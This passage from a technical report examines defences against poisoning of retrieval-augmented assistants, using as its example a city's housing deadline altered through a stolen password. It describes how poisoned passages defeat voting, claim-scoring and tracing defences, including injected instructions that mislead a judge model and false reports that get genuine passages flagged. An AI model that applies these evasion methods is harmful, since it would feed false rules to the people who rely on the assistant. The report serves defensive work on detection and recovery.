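It is also unclear what the detector responds to. If the activations reflect a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, a fact the model never learned would produce no conflict. Tan and colleagues took their test questions from public collections about widely known subjects and didn't include anything like a city's reporting deadline, which would be a much harder test.

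### Voting across isolated passages

If the retriever returns several passages on the same point, the true ones can outweigh the false ones. RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A false passage can then affect only the answer from its own group. Two correct answers may use different words, so the system compares keywords or combines the model's predictions as it writes.

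For certain questions, the design comes with a mathematical proof that the system will withstand a limited amount of corruption. A simple majority vote shows why there has to be a limit. If h groups support the true answer and c support the false one, the true answer wins only when

h > c

The city's deadline appears in the rule, a leaflet and the notes to a form. After one of these is falsely edited to "60 days", "30 days" still wins the vote by two to one. After a second false edit, "60 days" wins by the same margin, and the tenant sees no difference between the correct majority and the false one.

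The city has its best chance to catch the change in the weeks before that point. A two-to-one vote shows that official documents disagree about a deadline, and the system could report this to staff even while it still gives the right answer. Once somebody has altered all three documents, the vote is unanimous and there is no disagreement left to report.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, uses a newer way of combining passages. When one in five retrieved passages was poisoned, the model Vicuna-7B answered 68% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cautions that voting methods may fail when the poisoning is dense or the attacker has planned for the vote.

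*ReliabilityRAG* gives more weight to documents that rank as more reliable, and offers a guarantee when corruption is limited. The weighting makes sense on the open web, where an official site should count for more than an unknown blog. But if the official page has the false deadline, the extra weight favours the error.

### Comparing claims across sources

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, make a similar assumption, that true claims recur across independent sources while false ones tend to contradict each other. Their system treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim. An NLI model marks pairs of claims from different passages as supporting or contradicting each other, and each claim receives a score:

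s = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r

For each claim, n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust value for its website, and r is how well its passage matches the question compared with the best match. The system then removes claims that conflict with the rest.

Suppose the city's altered rule says 60 days while the leaflet and the form notes still say 30. Neither document supports the rule. With the standard trust value of 0.8 for an official site and an r of 1, the rule scores 0 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. The other two documents support each other, so if r is 0.9 for both, each scores 0.69 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 1.36. If somebody then changes the leaflet to 60 days too, the rule scores 1.39 and the form notes score 0.67.

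The remaining claims go to the model only if they come from at least two web domains and no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions. Otherwise, the model answers from memory, without using the retrieved passages.

Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that need long answers. They had a language model rewrite genuine passages to include errors but still read naturally. Some rewrites changed a single date, number or name. The scores below measure the factual quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers out of 100, averaged over the four sets. Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9.

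| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | – | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 49.8 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 29.2 | 78.0 |

RobustRAG did worse than no defence here, but half the passages were altered, far more than the small number it is designed to handle. With another model, Qwen3-8B, it beat ordinary RAG by 58.2 to 46.6 when half the passages were altered.

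MIRAGE's 78.0 in the last row came from the model's memory. The system rejected the retrieved passages for every question when all of them were altered, and for about half the questions when half were. Answering from memory works well for well-known subjects. Eletter and colleagues attribute the small gain over 75.9 to a more cautious prompt, not to better use of the evidence.

When every passage was altered, removing the requirement for two domains cut the score by 26.5%, while removing the limit on contradictions cut it by only 4.9%. The design of the test might explain part of the larger drop. The instructions for rewriting passages ruled out web addresses, and MIRAGE labels a passage "unknown" if it can't find one. If the altered passages lost their addresses, they would all have appeared to come from a single source, and the system would have rejected them regardless of their content.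 Eletter and colleagues also acknowledge that misinformation repeated across several sites can look trustworthy.

### When the altered document is the only authority

The city's deadline may appear on just one page, so a vote among pages would count only that one. MIRAGE's standard settings would reject the page whether it said 30 or 60, because all the city's official pages share one domain. The model would then have to guess a local rule it probably never learned. If the city relaxed the requirement to one domain, the altered page would pass with nothing to contradict it. *PRA-RAG* also notes that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content.

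When only one document supports an answer, the assistant can either repeat it or decline to answer. If it always declined, it would be useless for much of what tenants ask. The city could have it decline only when a deadline or amount has recently changed, and send those questions to the benefits office until somebody has checked the change.

For some pages, approval is enough to show that a change is correct. If the library service announces that a branch now closes at six, then that is the closing time, provided the announcement really came from the library service. A signature and an approval record are good evidence that it did. But the housing page reports a rule that the council made elsewhere, so an official's approval of the number 60 on the page doesn't change the regulation.

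For each page that reports a rule, the city could store a reference to the clause that sets the rule and have a program compare the numbers whenever either text changes. The regulations should come from a system that the page's editors can't write to, such as the council's legal records. An insider who changes the page from 30 to 60 would have to alter those records as well to avoid detection. The comparison would also catch an honest typing error and a page that was wrong before the city took its first hashes, neither of which leaves anything suspicious in the change history.

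## How can exposure be shortened and a corrupted index repaired?

Suppose the city never compares its pages with the regulations, and somebody uses an editor's stolen password to change the deadline from 30 to 60 days in three documents, one at a time. A housing adviser notices the error on 20 May, when a tenant brings in a printed answer.

| Moment | Date in this example |
|---|---|
| The first false document becomes retrievable | 3 March (notes to the form) |
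| Two more follow | 7 April (leaflet) and 5 May (the rule itself) |
| Somebody detects the error | 20 May, 10:00 |
| The assistant stops returning the false documents | 20 May, 10:20 |
| Staff delete them from the live database | 27 May |
| The last backup that contains them expires | 18 August |

Tenants were exposed for 78 days, of which the response took 20 minutes. Responding twice as fast would have shortened the exposure by only ten minutes, while finding the first edit within a week would have shortened it by 71 days. The deletion on 27 May did not shorten it at all, because the assistant had already stopped using the documents. Its only benefit was to prevent hidden copies from coming back into use.

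Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, distinguish two kinds of exposure. Unvetted exposure is how long a search can return content nobody has verified. Poisoning exposure is how long a search can return false content, verified or not. If a colleague approved each of the city's three edits before release, the unvetted exposure was zero, but the poisoning exposure was still 78 days.

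### Showing new content for a limited time

An assistant that must stay current can check new documents before releasing them, which delays them, or release them first and check later, which exposes users to any false claims in them. Xu and colleagues propose a protocol that releases new content immediately but hides it again if the check takes too long.

1. When a document arrives, the software runs a quick check, sets a deadline and stores the document as provisional. Searches can return it immediately, and it competes for the top k on equal terms.
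2. A verifier examines the document's source and, separately, its content. Both have to pass, because a document from a stolen account has a genuine source.
3. If the verifier records a pass before the deadline, the document becomes trusted and stays visible.
4. If the deadline comes first, a separate timer program hides the document.
5. If the document passes later, it returns as trusted. It never gets a second provisional period.

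Staff can still revoke a trusted document if they learn something new about it. The protocol limits unvetted exposure, E, to

E ≤ T + δ

where T is the visibility deadline, counted from the moment a search can first return the document, and δ is the delay between the deadline and the moment searches really stop returning it. With a deadline of 1 second and a delay of 0.4 seconds, nobody can retrieve an unverified document for longer than 1.4 seconds.

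The timer has to run separately from the verifier, because a backlog of checks in a shared queue would also delay the hiding. In a test with a 50-fold backlog, a separate timer kept exposure at about one deadline, while a shared queue let it grow to 50 deadlines.

The size of δ depends on how the database hides a document. One way is to change a label inside the vector index, but searches may not reflect the change immediately. In a single run on the Milvus database, under its two looser consistency settings, the median delay was about 0.3 seconds. Some delays exceeded 0.4 seconds, which would lengthen the possible exposure by more than 40% with a one-second deadline.

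The other way is to let the search run as usual and remove hidden documents from its results. This works immediately but can leave the model with too few passages. If the software needs k passages and requests αk candidates, it runs short when the hidden share of the candidates exceeds

1 − 1/α

With k = 5 and α = 2, the search returns ten candidates, and fewer than five remain if more than half are hidden. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection and used α = 2. Searches returned too few results 0.7% of the time when the hidden documents were scattered at random, and 8% of the time when they were on similar subjects. The city is more likely to hide documents on similar subjects, since it might withdraw all its housing pages at once. Requesting four times as many candidates as needed prevented the shortage in every test.

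### What the deadline achieved and what it cost

The main test used 600 newsgroup posts, false passages written to match particular questions, a simulated verifier that was slow but always correct, and a one-second deadline.

| Policy during a verification backlog | Times a search returned false text (median) |
|---|---|
| No verification | 49 |
| Release at once, verify later, no deadline | 34 |
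| Release at once, with the deadline | 7 |
| Verify before release | 0 |

When the verifier kept up, the second and third policies both scored 3, so the deadline helped only during a backlog. Exposure also rose with the length of the deadline, from one poisoned retrieval at 0.15 seconds to 14 at two seconds.

Verifying before release was the only policy with no exposure, but during the backlog it kept clean documents out of searches for 6.3 seconds. With the deadline policy they appeared within 3 milliseconds, but that comparison overstates its advantage because all of them reached the deadline unverified and then disappeared, typically for about five seconds. In each run, one was still missing when the test ended.

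The gap would be much longer if people did the checking. If the city's editors need two days to check a page and the deadline is one hour, a correct notice appears for an hour, disappears for 47 hours and then returns. The city would do better to check benefit rules before releasing them. Provisional release suits news that is useful for a short time, such as a library closing early because of a flood.

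The tests also only added documents, rather than replacing existing ones. If the city replaces its housing rule and the timer hides the new version, the assistant has no rule to use unless the database kept the old one. Leaving the old version visible until the check is complete would usually be safer, except when the rule has just become stricter.

The bound applies only to unverified content. If the verifier approves a false document by mistake, the document becomes trusted and the timer no longer affects it. When Xu and colleagues made the simulated verifier mistakenly approve one, two or three false passages, poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively.

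The next test used the decisions of a real detector. It caught 125 of 128 false texts of the type it was tuned for but only 4 of 64 false texts of another type, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean texts. In each replay of 300 new documents, it approved 38 false ones, and searches could still return all 38 when the test ended. Verifying before release gave the same result because it relied on the same detector. Neither policy would have shortened the city's 78 days if a colleague had approved the edits.

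### From a false answer to the passage behind it

The adviser who knows that "60 days" is wrong has information that no screening program had. A tracing program can use that information to look for the passage that produced this answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first such program for RAG. It retrieves the top k passages for the reported question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the reported answer. It sets aside those that do and searches again, until it has k passages that the model considers harmless. Repeated searches are needed because removing five false passages can bring up a sixth that ranked just below them. Across three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the false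 ones.

After removing the suspicious passages, the operator asks the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model itself, and the city has no reason to dismantle its corpus.

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the one behind RAGForensics, later found a serious weakness in the method. They tested it on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. The false texts contained instructions that also misled the model judging them. After the operator removed everything RAGForensics had found, the attacks still worked on 55 to 97% of the questions.

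Their replacement, RAGOrigin, measures each passage instead of asking a model for a verdict. It goes down the ranked list in groups of k passages and has the model answer from each group, continuing until only half of the groups tried have reproduced the wrong answer. It then scores every passage it has covered:

score = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

Similarity is how close the embeddings of the passage and the question are. Relevance is how much the passage helps a small language model predict the question's words, and influence is how likely the passage makes the wrong answer. The program rescales each measure so that its average is 0, then sorts the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

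Suppose the altered housing rule scores 1.2, 1.0 and 1.7 on the three measures, an average of 1.3. A leaflet that still gives 30 days scores 1.1, 0.9 and −0.8, an average of 0.4. Both passages are on the right subject, and only the third measure clearly separates them.

In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts and missed fewer than 1% of the false ones. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. RAGOrigin also worked when the attacker had deleted the documents with the correct answer, which is close to what an in-place edit does. However, the false texts in that test were written for an attack, not official pages with one changed number.

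Sorting scores into two groups always produces a high group, even if every passage is true. Zhang and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this by reporting a correct answer as false. If a stranger complains about "30 days", the program will trace the answer to the genuine rule and flag it as the passage responsible. The researchers recommend that a person confirm each report before anything is removed. In the city example, that person needs a copy of the regulation to check against.

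A tracing program that searches the current corpus may also find nothing if somebody has already changed the page back. *Needle-in-RAG* avoids this problem by recording, with each answer, the identifiers of the retrieved passages, the exact text that went into the prompt, the full prompt and the position of each passage in it.

After a complaint, the program hides parts of the recorded prompt and runs the model again. It hides whole passages first, then sentences, then phrases. If the assistant stops answering "60 days" when those two words are hidden, they are the likely cause. On one set of search questions, the text the program picked out overlapped with the text the attacker had planted by an average of 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the attack, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of RAGForensics adapted to pick out phrases reached 0.36 to 0.72 on a slightly smaller group of models. The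 program scored lower on a noisier collection of web pages, at 0.69 to 0.96.

Once staff have the exact phrase, they can search the rest of the corpus for it. But cutting the phrase out doesn't repair the page, because a tenant can't use a rule that is missing its number. *Needle-in-RAG* didn't test editing the passage and indexing it again. The program also relies partly on finding the wrong answer's words in a passage, so it might work less well on a rule softened from "must" to "should aim to".

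All three programs identify only text, so the city needs the document identifier in the chunk record and that document's version history to trace the passage to the stolen account.

### Repairing the city's index

The staff first stop the nightly collection, all other scheduled updates and any alias changes, because the next run could overwrite evidence or copy a false page again. They save the live index, its settings and its logs as they are, hide the altered rule, and send questions about reporting deadlines to the benefits office while they work.

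Next they look for the last sound version. If the city has 52 weekly snapshots, they can run the tenant's question on the middle one, then on the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until they find the week in which the answer changed. This takes about six tests and assumes that the answer changed only once.

The result can also mislead. The assistant may have kept answering "30 days" until somebody altered the rule itself on 5 May, even though the leaflet and the form notes had already been changed to 60 days. A restored version from 4 May would then look right. The staff list everything the stolen account edited and compare each text with the regulations, starting with the oldest edit. They find that the last sound version is from 2 March.

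It is better to restore the March text only for the documents that the account touched than to put the whole index back to 2 March. At 200 changes a week, the city would lose about 2,200 updates by restoring everything. Nearly all of those updates are genuine, and some corrected earlier errors.

How much to withdraw depends on what the staff know. Xu and colleagues label each vector with its source, its delivery batch and its document, so that an operator can withdraw any of these without rebuilding the store. In their test, all three options removed every false item, but the collateral removal of clean content differed:

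| What the operator withdraws | Collateral removal of clean content |
|---|---|
| Everything from the source | about 83% |
| Everything in the batch | about 43% |
| Only the items identified as false | 0% |

The last row looks best because the testers already knew which items were false. The adviser reported one false answer, but the city had three false documents. Xu and colleagues advise withdrawing the whole source if somebody has stolen its credentials, and single items only if there is good evidence that no others are affected. So the city should withdraw everything the account has edited since the theft and readmit each document after checking it. If nobody knows when the theft happened, that could mean everything the account has ever edited.

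The staff also correct the source pages, because otherwise the collection software would bring back the 60 days the first night it runs. They then build a new index beside the old one and compute its embeddings from the approved texts. Copying the old embeddings would be faster but would also copy any that the intruder had replaced.

Before the switch, they query the new index for the deadline in several wordings and check the retrieved passages as well as the answers. If the answer is correct but the false leaflet still ranks third among the retrieved passages, the repair isn't finished. They also ask about subjects nobody touched, in case the rebuild has broken something else.

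The staff clear the caches after the switch, because while the old index is still live, the next tenant's question can fill them with "60 days" again. A cached answer can also outlast any deadline on visibility, and Xu and colleagues' protocol does not cover cache consistency. Once the caches are empty, the staff repeat the test questions on the live service, close the stolen account and restart the updates.

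### Correcting the answers already given

Repairing the index gives future tenants the right deadline but doesn't correct the answers tenants received in April. To find those tenants, the city needs a log that links each answer to the passages retrieved for it. Searching the log for the identifiers and hashes of the three altered passages finds every answer that could have used them, including some that were correct. Searching for "60 days" would miss an answer that said "two months".

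Suppose the search finds 120 answers, 48 of which gave the wrong deadline. The newest of these are the most urgent. A tenant whose pay rose on 10 May has until 9 June to report it, so a message sent on 20 May leaves 20 days. If a tenant's pay rose in March, the deadline has passed and only the benefits office can help, for example by accepting the late report without a penalty.

If the assistant doesn't ask for names, the city can't contact anyone directly. It can put a notice on the housing page and in the assistant, and tell its advisers what to look for. If the log goes back only 30 days, the city also can't find any answer from before 20 April, when the first false document had already been live for almost seven weeks.

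### How a backup can undo the repair

Backups also preserve false text. If the city makes one every night and keeps each for 90 days, the copy from 20 May exists until 18 August. If a disk fails in July and the newer copies are damaged, a technician who doesn't know about the incident might restore an older one. The assistant could then answer "60 days" again, even though the index was restored without error.

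Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a tombstone for each withdrawn item, a record that the item must not return. The restore program reads the tombstones and leaves those items out. The city has to keep the tombstones as long as any copy of the false text exists, which here means until at least 18 August, or longer if somebody made an extra copy for the investigation. Xu and colleagues didn't test restoring or re-indexing, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

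This could fail in two ways. If the tombstones are in the same database as the documents, restoring an old backup also restores the old list, which doesn't contain the withdrawals of 20 May. The list needs to be kept separately and loaded after the backup. A tombstone could also block too much or too little. One that names the housing page would block the corrected page too. If it holds the hash of the false text instead, it would miss the same sentence when new software cuts the page into different chunks. Testing the deadline question after every restore would catch both mistakes.

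### What the guidance asks for

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) recommends restricting access to the vector store, accepting only validated data from trusted sources, reviewing data from different sources before combining it, and keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends regularly auditing the knowledge base for hidden code and poisoning.

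The advice on sources would not have stopped the person with the stolen password, since the city's own housing department was the trusted source. An audit might have found the edits, but OWASP doesn't specify what to compare the documents with or how often. Logs would be the most useful of its recommendations after an incident. OWASP recommends them for detecting and responding to suspicious behaviour, but doesn't specify that they should include the text of the passages or the answers. The city needs that text to trace an error and find the tenants who received it. The entry doesn't cover rollback, caches, backups or correcting past answers.

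The 2026 list keeps vector and embedding weaknesses as a category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the entry fell from eighth to ninth place, with its scope unchanged. For the first time, OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 publicly recorded incidents.

NIST's guide to data integrity, which describes monitoring files and databases separately, is closer to what the city's investigators need, although it was written for ordinary records rather than embeddings. Neither document settles how long to keep the logs. Tenants' questions can include details of their income and health, which is a reason to delete the logs early, but a city that deletes them after 30 days can't repair the effects of an error that lasted 78 days.
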